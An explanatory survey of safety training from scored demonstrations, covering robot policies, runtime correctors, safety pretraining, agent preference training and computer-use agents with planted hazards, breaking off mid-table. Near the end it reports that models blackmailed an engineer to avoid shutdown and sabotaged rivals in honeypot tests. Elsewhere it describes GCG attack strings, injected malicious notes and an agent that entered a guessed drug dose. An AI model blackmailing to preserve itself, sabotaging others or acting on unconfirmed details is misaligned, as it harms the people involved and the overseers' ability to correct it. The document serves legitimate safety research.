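The second step is to compute each action's advantage from the change in this prediction. The robot acts 50 times a second, and Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, look one second ahead:

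$$A_t = -50 + V_{t+50} - V_t.$$

Suppose the value model predicts that 1,000 steps remain. If it predicts 930 one second (50 steps) later, the robot has made 70 steps of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is +20. If the robot fumbles and the new prediction is 990, the advantage is −40.

Each action then gets the label "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own data counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the cloned policy was reliable but slow, they lowered the share to about 10%. Recap trains the policy with these labels as an input, which is normally set to "positive" when the robot is in use.

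Labelling actions instead of whole runs helps find the cause of a failure. If the robot grips an espresso machine's portafilter (the handle with the coffee basket) at the wrong angle, it will have trouble only later, when it tries to insert the portafilter. A good value model lowers its prediction at the grip, so the grip gets the negative label.

The data include demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections in which a person takes over after a mistake. Amin and colleagues always label corrections "positive" because they assume that experts correct well. As in DAgger, the corrections provide examples from states the policy itself reaches. The researchers then retrain the value model and the policy, and can repeat the cycle.

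During the initial training on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, Amin and colleagues compute each action's advantage from how the rest of the run went. This needs only one prediction per action, but the estimate is noisier, so an ordinary action in a lucky run can still get a positive label.

### Laundry, boxes and espresso

The table shows how much practice data each task used and how the final policy performed. The changes are relative to the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations, before any practice. Throughput is the number of successes per hour.

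| Task | Practice data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 runs | Throughput up by about 50%, success above 90% |
| Varied laundry | 450 runs, plus 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Espresso | 414 runs, plus 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Box assembly | Two rounds of 600 runs, plus 360 with corrections | Throughput doubled, about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

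These gains can't be attributed to the labels alone, because the final policies also had new data and, on three of the tasks, human corrections. Amin and colleagues tested the labels better on T-shirts and shorts, where they gave the same practice data to two other training methods. Weighting each action by its advantage led to a reasonable success rate but a much slower policy. They argue that weighting in effect discards much of the data. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also fell far short of Recap.

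Another experiment tested whether Recap could eliminate a specific error. The researchers laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the earlier policy to fold it with the collar facing down, and counted every such fold as a failure. After two rounds of 600 runs, without corrections or new demonstrations, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. A company could define a safety violation as a failure in the same way. However, the robot learned from its own failures, which would be unacceptable if those failures were collisions with pedestrians.

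### Why a positive label doesn't mean a safe action

The labels in π∗0.6 measure progress on the task, not safety. A movement that saves time gets a positive label even if it narrowly misses someone's hand. Harm affects the label only if it delays the robot or makes the run a failure. In the espresso task, for example, spilling the coffee counts as a failure.

The car company would have the same problem if it trained a value model to predict the time to the destination. Suppose running a red light saves 30 seconds and causes a crash once in 10,000 times. Running the light then has a positive advantage unless the penalty for a crash exceeds 300,000 seconds, or about three and a half days of driving. Amin and colleagues scale their values by the length of a task's longest run, which suggests that the penalty for a failure is about the length of one very long run, far too little to deter a rare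 but serious harm.

Stronger conditioning could make this worse. Engineers can strengthen conditioning by exaggerating the difference between the policy's behaviour with and without the label. Amin and colleagues found that high settings can cause overly aggressive motions, so they use moderate ones.

The robot also worked outside the laboratory, folding 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home and assembling 59 boxes in a chocolate-packaging operation. These runs show endurance in real surroundings, but Physical Intelligence did not publish how often the robot collided with or damaged anything.

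### Human grades and unfamiliar kitchens

For the successor model, π0.7, people graded the quality of recorded runs from 1 to 5 and marked segments that contained mistakes. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) gave the policy these labels and each run's length as inputs. When they use the policy, they set these inputs to quality 5, no mistakes and a short run.

The researchers compared this with filtering by training eight models to fold laundry. Each model learned from the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the human demonstrations, or from all of them, with or without the grades and other labels. As the researchers added worse demonstrations, the models trained with labels kept improving, while those trained without them could get worse. This is good evidence that conditioning can use poor demonstrations that a filter would discard, at least when "poor" means slow or untidy.

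Conditioning has a disadvantage for safety, however, because the policy also learns the poor behaviour that filtering would remove, and might reproduce it if somebody asks for quality 1. Ai and colleagues also leave out all these labels for 15% of the training examples so that the model can work without them. If the car company did the same and the label went missing on the road, the policy would drive like the average driver in the recordings.

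π0.7 also had to follow sequences of instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data. It did much better there than the company's earlier models. In another test, it folded shirts on a type of robot for which it had no laundry data and succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced human operators, who had never folded shirts with that robot either, succeeded 80.6% of the time.

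Success rates were often above 90% on familiar tasks but between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues caution that their dataset is so large and varied that they can't be sure what is new. They measured success and progress, but not whether the robots broke objects or endangered people. They also tested the effect of removing the quality labels only on familiar tasks, so it is unknown whether asking for quality 5 helps in an unfamiliar kitchen.

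### Correcting a policy while it runs

Two systems from the University of New Hampshire correct the cloned policy's actions, without changing the policy itself, when the robot is about to leave a region that they classify as safe. In both, "safe" means that the robot is likely to complete its task.

The first system, from *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026), gives each moment three scores, for whether the object is in view, whether the camera image resembles those in the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp. One network combines the scores into a margin, which is positive if success still looks possible. A second network, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the lowest margin in the rest of the run, since one bad moment can ruin it. If the margins were 0.6, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.5, the lowest would be −0.1, although their average is positive. When $Q$ is negative, the system adjusts the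 action in small steps in the direction that raises $Q$ fastest.

The second network needs examples of failure. Ahmed and Begum built a three-dimensional replica of the scene from 100 photographs and ran the policy in it about 500 times per task, with displaced objects and added noise. About 40% of these runs failed. This is an easy way to get flagged examples without breaking a robot, but the replica had predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality.

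*To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) presents a method that needs no failed runs. It defines a safe region of gripper positions from which the target is visible and the policy's own vision network receives a familiar-looking image. A controller keeps the robot in this region while changing the policy's actions as little as possible.

The table shows success rates on a real robot arm, where Ahmed and colleagues tested Crossway Diffusion, one of the two policies they used.

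| System | Test | Policy alone | With corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and Begum | Picking up a sweet, objects moved | 25% | 100% |
| Ahmed and Begum | Moving an object to a bowl, objects moved | 20% | 100% |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Sorting sweets, familiar conditions | 62% | 86% |
| Ahmed and colleagues | New starting positions and disturbances | 50% | 82% |
| Ahmed and colleagues | New distracting objects | 52% | 84% |
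| Ahmed and colleagues | All of these changes together | 42% | 84% |

The policies alone were unreliable. The policy in *TAIL-Safe* failed at least three times in four when objects were moved by up to 5 cm and turned by up to 30°. The corrections made the whole system much more reliable, but they did not improve the policy itself, so it would be just as fragile without them.

The perfect scores come from 50 real runs per task under each condition. (The 25% can't be exact, since it would mean 12.5 successes.) The changes were new to the policy, but the system correcting it had already covered them in training, because they were within the range used to train $Q$. Ahmed and Begum report that the predictions become unreliable for larger displacements. The distracting objects in the other study are a harder test, because they did not appear in the demonstrations that define the safe region.

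A simpler way to detect trouble is to train several policies and stop when they disagree. Ahmed and Begum tried this with five policies, but it was barely better than guessing because the policies tended to choose the same wrong action.

Neither system checks directly for danger to people, and neither team tested what happens if someone reaches towards the sweet. The unfamiliar image might trigger a correction, but the arm could also continue as long as the sweet stayed visible.

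### A wall absent from the demonstrations

In *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) changed the surroundings of a small robotic car and counted collisions. They used expert recordings that contained only the car's positions, without the driver's actions or any safety labels.

Their method learns a barrier function $h(s)$, which should be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In its simplest form, the rule for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

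$$h(s') \ge (1-\kappa)\,h(s),$$

where $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\kappa = 0.2$ and $h$ starts at 1, it may fall to 0.8, then 0.64, and so on. The car can approach the boundary more and more slowly but never cross it. If the car is already outside, $h$ is negative, and the rule requires it to move back towards safety.

To learn $h$, the researchers build this rule into the classifier of adversarial imitation methods such as GAIL. Training raises $h$ in the experts' states and lowers it in the learner's, so it treats everything the experts did as safe and everything the learner does as unsafe. Positive-unlabelled learning tries to correct the second assumption. Vishwakarma and colleagues warn that the boundary can be too cautious if the experts showed only a few of the valid routes. They suggest adding flagged demonstrations to the unsafe examples, but did not test this.

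The learner practised in a simulated maze whose horizontal walls changed position. For the test, the researchers added a vertical wall in the middle, which was absent from both the demonstrations and the practice maze. The learner had met other walls in practice, so this one was new in position and direction but was not a new kind of hazard.

A real car then made five runs in each of four obstacle layouts, which were also new to it. MPAIL, one of the methods tested, plans ahead with a model of the car's motion, while GAIL trains a policy that chooses actions directly.

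| Method | Collision rate, simulation | Collisions, real car | Goal reached, real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 20.5% | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GAIL with barrier | 0% | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| MPAIL | 12.3% | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| MPAIL with barrier | 0% | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

Each simulation figure is an average over five training runs. A third method, AIRL, also had no collisions in simulation without the barrier, so the lack of collisions there is, alone, weak evidence that the barrier prevents them. The real-car tests provide better evidence, because if the six MPAIL collisions had been spread randomly across the 40 runs with and without the barrier, all six would have landed in the same group only about 2% of the time.

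The tests on the real car also showed a weakness in GAIL that had not appeared in simulation. With the barrier, GAIL earned nearly as much reward as MPAIL in simulation, but on the real car it reached the goal once, while MPAIL reached it 13 times. GAIL had no collisions, but this is weak evidence that it can drive safely, because a car that rarely gets near its goal has fewer chances to hit anything on the way.

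Even for MPAIL, 20 runs are too few to establish a low collision rate. A car that collides in 14% of its runs would have about a 5% chance of completing 20 without a collision. A car that collides in 45% of its runs would have about the same chance of completing the five runs in a single layout without one. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 independent runs without a collision, and the result would apply only to the mix of layouts in the test.

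## Language models trained on scored text and scored agent trajectories

A robotic car needs hours to complete 20 runs, while a language model can write thousands of test texts in that time. Tests of language models can therefore detect much rarer failures than tests of robots. Many language model tests also measure unwanted behaviour directly rather than task completion.

### Next-word prediction as imitation

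Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next token, a word or word fragment, in a vast collection of text. This stage is called pretraining. For a document $x$ of $n$ tokens, training maximises

$$\log \pi_\theta(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1}).$$

This is the behaviour cloning loss with the sign reversed, and the demonstrators are everyone whose writing is in the collection. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) point out that the model learns to imitate these writers' falsehoods, insults and buggy code along with everything else.

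A program can score each document, sentence or line of code, so developers have the same options as the car company. Korbak and colleagues compared several of them on three kinds of unwanted text. For insults and threats, a classifier estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic. For personal information, a program counted details such as names, addresses and card numbers. For code, a program counted violations of PEP8, the Python style guide, which make code untidy but not dangerous. The models were small even for 2023, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens of text.

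| Method | Treatment of a low-scoring sentence or line |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Drops the whole document if its average score is too low, and repeats the remaining documents to fill the training budget |
| Conditional training | Puts a "bad" marker in front of it, and a "good" marker in front of better ones |
| Unlikelihood training | Lowers the probability of each of its tokens |
| Reward-weighted regression | Multiplies its term in the objective by $e^{R/\beta}$, which is smaller for a lower score $R$ |
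| Advantage-weighted regression | Does the same, but first subtracts the score that the model expected |

Unlikelihood training teaches a model to avoid bad sentences by adding $\log(1-p)$ to the objective for each of their tokens, where $p$ is the token's probability. This term is −2.3 at $p = 0.9$, −0.11 at $p = 0.1$ and −0.01 at $p = 0.01$. It never rises above zero, so there is almost nothing to gain from making an improbable token even less likely. A negative weight on $\log p$ has no such limit, because the term it adds grows without bound as $p$ approaches zero.

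With conditional training, the user starts each text with the "good" marker. In theory, conditioning and filtering lead to the same policy when they use the same labels and have unlimited data. In these experiments the labels differed, because filtering scored whole documents and conditional training scored sentences or lines. A document filter may keep a page that contains one insult, and when it removes a page, it also removes the polite sentences on it. Korbak and colleagues found that conditional training worked substantially better with a marker for each sentence or line than with one for the whole document.

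### What conditional training achieved

Korbak and colleagues had each model write 4,096 texts without a prompt and scored them. Conditional training cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering was the best or second-best method on all three tasks, but on the personal information and code tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method, judging by how far the model's predictions differed from GPT-3's. The two weighting methods reduced unwanted text only slightly and also made the models less capable.

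Models trained with conditional training did about as well as ordinarily trained models on tests of language understanding. Conditional training did less well on writing working programs, where filtering and both weighting methods matched or beat it.

The researchers then used another language model to write prompts that would provoke unwanted text. Over ten rounds, it wrote new prompts using the most successful ones so far as examples. Conditional training and filtering were the most robust overall. Unlikelihood training was the most robust against toxicity but the least robust for personal information. Scores for unwanted text were still rising after the tenth round for every model trained on feedback, so a determined attacker would probably have provoked worse text.

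It also helped to use the scores from the start. On personal information, a model with conditional training throughout scored 0.0013, one that switched to it halfway scored 0.0018, and one that switched for the last tenth scored 0.0023. (The paper gives the amount of conditional training for the third model as 3.3 billion tokens, apparently a slip for 330 million.) However, correcting a faulty scorer then means repeating all of pretraining. The forum post *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, which summarises the paper, suggests developing the scorer with short fine-tuning runs and using it in pretraining only after thorough testing.

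The unprompted texts resemble the training text because the model generates them from what it has learned, with no prompt to steer it. The hostile prompts are less like the training text. Both tests used the same scorer that had labelled the training data. If that scorer failed to detect a kind of insult, the model could learn it as "good" text, and the tests would not detect it either.

The text that follows a marker can also counteract its effect, because both reach the model in a single stream. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the two markers with 844 features of meaning, which reach the model through a separate channel that the text can't alter. Its three-billion-parameter model resisted hostile prompts that worked on comparable open models.

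### A warning tag inside unsafe passages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, worked on a larger scale, training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens of text. They rated text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). Each score was the higher of two ratings, one from a general language model following written instructions and the other from a small classifier trained on 10,000 examples that GPT-4 had labelled.

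Taking the higher of the two ratings makes the scoring strict. Suppose each scorer misses 20% of unsafe passages and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. Together they miss 4% of the unsafe passages but wrongly flag almost 10% of the safe ones. Two language models will miss some of the same passages, so the reduction in misses is probably smaller.

Wrongly flagging a passage does less harm here than with a filter, because Maini and colleagues transformed flagged passages rather than simply deleting them. A language model rewrote passages rated 1 to 3 with an explanation of the risks. For example, it turned a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Passages rated 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. The researchers also turned these dialogues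 into articles with a moral lesson.

They also inserted a special warning tag at a random 5% of positions in unsafe passages, and never in safe ones. The model learns to predict this tag like any other token, so a well-calibrated model should give it a probability of about 0.05 times the probability that the passage is unsafe. A tag probability of 0.04 therefore corresponds to an estimated 80% chance that the passage is unsafe. The model predicts a bad score as it writes, unlike in conditional training, where the user asks for a good one.

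The decoding method, Safe Beam Search, uses this prediction to choose between possible continuations. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial texts, extends each with a number of likely tokens, and retains the most probable results. Before this final selection, Safe Beam Search computes the probability that each candidate's next token would be the tag, and discards the half of the candidates with the highest values. If four candidates have tag probabilities of 0.040, 0.030, 0.004 and 0.001, it discards the first two, however fluent they are.

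The rule is relative, which is a weakness. If all four candidates had tag probabilities near 0.05, the rule would still keep two. The method can choose the least harmful continuation available, but it has no threshold at which it stops writing.

### Why training only on safe text backfired

Maini and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. Right after pretraining, the rate was 44% for a model trained on ordinary text and 11% for the safety-pretrained one. After all the models received the same kind of instruction training, which included examples of refusals, their rates were low and similar. When the researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, the rate nearly quadrupled for the model with ordinary pretraining but rose only slightly for the safety-pretrained one.

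The table shows attack rates after this harmless fine-tuning. From the third row on, each row adds one measure to the row before.

| Pretraining | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text (rated 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tag and Safe Beam Search | 8.4% |

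Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe than no filtering. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. Similarly, the strict filter on driving data removes every example of recovering from tailgating along with the tailgating itself.

Filtering can still help keep knowledge with dangerous uses out of a model. Castillo and colleagues cite work by O'Brien and colleagues, who removed such knowledge from pretraining text and made models more resistant to hostile fine-tuning. A model can't give instructions it never learned, but it has to recognise that a request is harmful in order to refuse it.

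The evidence for using the tag early is weaker than it looks. The attack rate was about 8% with the tag in pretraining, and about 30% with ordinary pretraining and the tag only in the instruction data. But the model with the lower rate was apparently also trained on the rewritten passages, refusals and moral lessons, which reduce the rate to 20% without any tag. If so, the tag and its decoding method account for about 12 percentage points of that model's improvement over one trained on unaltered text, compared with about 9 points when the tag was added late.

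The test requests came from four public collections, including HarmBench and AdvBench, and not from the training text, but their subjects are familiar. The refusal dialogues cover malware, fraud, harassment, physical harm and similar topics, which are also common in such collections. These tests show that refusals extend to new requests about known kinds of harm.

### When to introduce the safety measures

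*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, used the same model size, text and measures, but introduced the measures at the start of the 600 billion tokens, after 20%, after 60%, or never. Before the measures were introduced, the model saw only safe text.

With ordinary decoding, the safest models immediately after pretraining were those that started after 20% or 60%. The least safe was the model that saw only safe text throughout, which supports the earlier finding about filtering. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. With Safe Beam Search, starting from the beginning was best at every stage, perhaps because the model needs long training to predict the tag accurately. A simple classifier also separated safe from harmful text more cleanly using the internal activations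 of models that had started early.

Optimised attacks gave a different result. Sam and colleagues used the GCG algorithm to find a string of characters that makes a particular model more likely to comply when added to a harmful request. With Safe Beam Search, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted these attacks significantly better than the one that started immediately. With ordinary decoding, the starting point made no noticeable difference. A developer who expects such attacks might therefore choose a later start than one who expects plain requests.

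The models lost little ability. Average accuracy on seven standard tests was 37.2% with an immediate start, 36.7% and 35.6% with the two later starts, and 36.1% with safe text only.

The starting point also determines how much safety material a model sees. An immediate start leaves all 600 billion tokens for the modified mixture, while a start at 60% leaves 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that more safety material did not consistently make the models safer. That means more is not always better, but if an intermediate amount were best, the results would look much the same even if timing had no effect. A cleaner experiment would give every model the same amount of safety material at different times.

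All the tests except the GCG strings came from Maini and colleagues, so they resemble the training dialogues in the same way. The GCG strings are much less like the training data because the algorithm optimises them against the finished model.

### Replacing the continuation and keeping the unsafe beginning

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* that filtering a text collection leaves a model unable to handle unsafe inputs. Rewriting whole documents has the same problem, because the model no longer sees the unsafe text that a user might type. They instead keep the unsafe beginning of a document and train the model on a safe continuation.

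The method divides each document into a beginning and the next 128 tokens. The candidate continuations are the original and, depending on the variant, either a rewritten version or up to 16 attempts by the model being trained. A second language model judges the candidates for safety and quality, and training favours the best over the worst. This is like the corrections in DAgger, except that people wrote most of the text leading up to the problem, whereas in DAgger the policy's own actions lead to it.

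When Tan and colleagues continued training a model with 1.4 billion parameters, its average safety score rose from 76.9 to 91.1. Continued training on a cleaner collection of ordinary text left the score at 77.0, and training on the unfiltered collection lowered it to 75.5. Imitating the rewritten continuations without a judge raised the score to 86.5, about two thirds of the full gain, but barely improved writing quality.

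Safety scores can be misleading by themselves. When the researchers trained the model on just one of its own attempts each time, without a judge, it scored 99.5 for safety because it had collapsed into writing meaningless strings of words and symbols, which are harmless.

The gains also depended on how closely the test resembled the training data:

| Test | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Reduction |
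|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out documents from the training collection | 32.0% | 6.6% | 79% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 11.9% | 4.0% | 66% |
| ToxiGen | 19.9% | 6.9% | 65% |
| Unsafe questions from XSTest | 60.5% | 51.0% | 16% |

RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen test whether a model writes toxic text, a task close to its training. The XSTest questions ask for things a model should decline to provide, and the trained model still answered about half of them unsafely. Learning to continue toxic documents politely seems to have taught it little about refusing requests.

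Users do not always want safe continuations. A screenwriter, for example, may need dialogue for a villain. Tan and colleagues suggest that markers like those of Korbak and colleagues could be used to switch between safe and unsafe continuations. The model would then retain the unsafe behaviour, just as a robot policy conditioned on quality grades retains behaviour learned from poor demonstrations.

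### Training pairs from 3,888 scored trajectories

A person has to act on a chatbot's harmful text before it does harm, but an agent with tools can do the harm itself, even if the user didn't ask for anything harmful. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) gives the example of a request to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying by how much. One agent found an old prescription, guessed a new dose of 1,500 mg twice a day and entered it, when it would have been safer to ask the user for the dose.

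Plaut ran 27 language models on the 144 tasks of ToolEmu, a benchmark in which another language model simulates the tools. This produced 3,888 trajectories. Two judge models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, each scored every trajectory from 0 to 3 for safety and from 0 to 3 for helpfulness. The agent that guessed the dose got 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness.

The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of trajectories for the same task. With 27 trajectories per task there are 351 possible pairs, or 50,544 over all the tasks. Plaut kept a pair only if the scores differed by at least 2, which left 11,073 pairs for safety according to one judge and 13,380 according to the other. If $\tau_+$ is the better trajectory and $\tau_-$ the worse, the loss for a pair is

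$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_-)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, and $\beta$ controls how far the new model may move from it. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the better trajectory 20 times as probable and the worse one a twentieth as probable, the loss falls to 0.44 with $\beta = 0.1$.

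This is the loss that Brown and colleagues used to learn rewards from rankings, applied directly to the policy. The agent learns from the contrast between two trajectories, and making the worse one less probable lowers the loss, so the method isn't pure imitation. The demonstrations and their scores still limit what the agent can learn.

### Whether safety survived helpfulness training

Plaut trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their developers had already given them safety training, but on ToolEmu they tended to act at the first opportunity without gathering information. Training on the safety pairs made them much safer. One of them responded to the metformin request after this training by asking for the new dose.

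A second round of training, on the helpfulness pairs, undid little of this. Plaut measures persistence as

$$\frac{\text{Safety}(\text{safety, then helpfulness}) - \text{Safety}(\text{helpfulness only})}{\text{Safety}(\text{safety only}) - \text{Safety}(\text{helpfulness only})}.$$

If helpfulness training alone gave a safety score of 1.0, safety training alone gave 2.5, and the two in sequence gave 2.26, persistence would be 84%. Persistence did average 84% for both values of $\beta$ that Plaut tested, with individual results between 64% and 105%. When helpfulness training came first, the safety training that followed removed nearly all the gains in helpfulness.

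Plaut's method of selecting pairs may explain part of this asymmetry. An agent that notices missing information and offers the user clear options typically scores 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. Since the highest score is 3 and the scores in a pair must differ by at least 2, a trajectory that scores 2 for helpfulness can never be the worse one in a pair. Helpfulness training therefore never directly discourages asking, whereas safety training does discourage finishing the task unsafely, which scores 0 or 1 for safety. Repeating the experiment with a minimum gap of 1 would show how much this matters. Plaut also mentions, and has not ruled out, the simpler possibility that the helpfulness training was ineffective for some general reason.

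Across all the training schemes, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation. Training on both scores at once followed the same trade-off, although GPT-5.1 and some other models in the data were both safe and helpful. This combined training used only 2,093 pairs from one judge and 3,580 from the other.

This persistence seems to conflict with the results of Maini and colleagues, whose ordinary model lost much of its safety after training on harmless mathematics. But the two experiments used different training methods and different definitions of safety. Refusing a harmful request may be easier or harder to unlearn than checking a dose before entering it.

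For each run, Plaut trained on half of the tasks and tested on the other half. To guard against learning one judge's quirks, the tests used the judge that had not scored the training data. The test tasks were new but similar to the training tasks, since they came from the same benchmark and used the same simulator and style of instruction.

### Computer-use agents and planted hazards

Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) stay closer to plain imitation in *Beyond Task Completion*. Their agent sees only screenshots and operates a computer by mouse and keyboard. They made training tasks from ordinary jobs, such as filling in a spreadsheet, and planted hazards in some of them. The hazards were deceptive pop-ups, misleading text on the screen, fake websites, stray login details and notes with malicious instructions. Each job could still be done without touching the hazard.

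A program checks for the hazard after every action. If $r_c$ is the score for completing the job and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of forbidden steps, a trajectory's total score is

$$r(\tau) = r_c(\tau)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[(s_t,a_t) \notin \mathcal{H}\big].$$

A single forbidden step makes the product zero and marks the whole trajectory unsafe, even if the agent finishes the job and removes all traces of the mistake. An agent that avoids the hazard by giving up also scores badly, because its $r_c$ is low. The check does not rely on a lenient model judge, but it covers only the planted hazards.

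The training set contained 2,199 successful trajectories without a hazard, 460 in which the agent recognised a hazard and still finished the job, and 81 refusals of harmful requests or jobs with no safe solution. Kang and colleagues filtered strictly. They had built 914 tasks and kept about half that number of hazard trajectories. The filter excluded any trajectory in which the agent typed something into a fake website, noticed its mistake and backed out, so the trained agent has no example of how to recover.

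They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on these trajectories and tested it on OSWorld and OS-BLIND. OSWorld measures success at ordinary computer tasks. OS-BLIND gives the agent harmless instructions in settings where carrying them out can cause harm. Its attack-avoidance rate is the share of tasks in which the agent did not complete the harmful outcome.

| Training | OSWorld success | OS-BLIND avoidance |
|---|---|---|
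| None (original model) | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and more refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three, then reinforcement learning | 54.2% | 64.3% |

The 81 refusals, 3% of the training set, account for nearly all of the improvement in avoidance. Without them, avoidance was 13%. Demonstrations of avoiding hazards contributed little to that score, but they helped the agent remain useful. When Kang and colleagues replaced them with more refusals, OSWorld success fell by 6.5 points and avoidance hardly changed.

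The trained agent also became far safer than the model that supplied most of its demonstrations. Qwen3.7-Plus, which produced the 2,199 ordinary trajectories, avoided only 5% of the attacks. An imitator can thus be safer than its main demonstrator if its training data also includes even a small number of the right examples.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the agent practised on 961 new tasks without hazards. It made eight attempts at each task, and training reinforced those that scored above the average of the eight. If two of the eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a credit of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. The method divides this credit evenly among the steps, so each step of a 15-step success gets 0.05. Nothing in this stage rewards safety, yet avoidance fell by only 2 points, or 6 of the 300 test tasks, which could easily be chance. The gain on OSWorld, about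 16 of 361 tasks, is also modest evidence of a change. The stage lasted at most 100 rounds, and longer training on task success alone might reduce safe behaviour further.

The OSWorld test is close to the training because Kang and colleagues built their tasks in OSWorld's format, with office programs and web browsers. OS-BLIND is a stronger test of new situations because its tasks come from another team and don't use the planted hazards. However, its score counts an agent as equally successful whether it finishes the job safely, refuses, or gets lost in a menu. Because the refusals produced most of the gain, the agent may have avoided many of the attacks by declining jobs, including some it could have done safely.

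## Whether safe behaviour carries over to new situations in language models

Kang and colleagues' agent may have learned to recognise harm, or only to refuse more tasks. Demonstrations are often consistent with both. For example, a model that declines a hundred chances to cheat may have learned that cheating is wrong, or only to recognise those hundred cases, and nobody can tell which until it faces a different situation.

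A transcript can contain both actions and the reasons for them, whereas a recording of a driver contains only the actions. Researchers can therefore change the reasoning in a transcript while keeping the action the same, and test whether a model trained on good reasons as well as good actions behaves better in new situations than one trained only on good actions.

### Ten thousand refused temptations

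In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that models from several developers, including its own Claude models, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to train this behaviour out of later models. The researchers used three honeypots, which are tests that give an agent an opportunity to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's average misconduct rate was 22%.

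They first trained the model on examples of safe behaviour in situations much like the honeypots. Claude generated scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and could reach it by unethical means, such as sabotaging a rival AI system. A judge model removed every transcript in which the assistant used such means. Training on the remaining transcripts, about 10,000 of them or 30 million tokens, lowered the misconduct rate only to 15%.

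This filter was about as good as the car company could hope for, since the training situations closely resembled the test and the assistant did the right thing in all of them. Filtering by the score of a preference model, a network that predicts which responses people prefer, did even worse. Kutasov and colleagues believe that this preference model, like Claude itself at the time, was poor at judging how an assistant should behave in such situations.

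Next they changed the reasoning in the responses by adding an instruction to the system prompt (the text that sets a model's role) during generation. For instance, they instructed the model to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training and again kept only transcripts in which the assistant declined. With the best instruction, the misconduct rate fell to about 3%.

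Two transcripts show the difference. In one, generated without the instruction, an assistant that assesses damaged ships reads staff emails suggesting that it sabotage a rival system. It spends most of its response on how the rival threatens its goals, then declines. In the other, generated with the instruction, an assistant explains that changing performance data would falsify records, and plans to object openly to an unfair comparison between two systems.

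One likely reason this matters is that the behaviour cloning loss counts every token of a response, and the explanation usually has many more tokens than the decision. If 20 tokens out of 400 state the decision and the rest explain it, a filter that checks only the decision leaves 95% of the terms in the loss unchecked.

### Advice on somebody else's dilemma

A model that does well on honeypots after training on near-copies of them might still behave badly elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a training set that looks quite different from the honeypots. In it, a user faces a dilemma where they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or weakening oversight, and the assistant gives advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a threshold, asks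 what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

The assistant in these conversations has no job to lose and no tools to misuse. Even so, 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts with ethical reasoning:

| Training data | Misconduct rate on the honeypots |
|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 4) | 22% |
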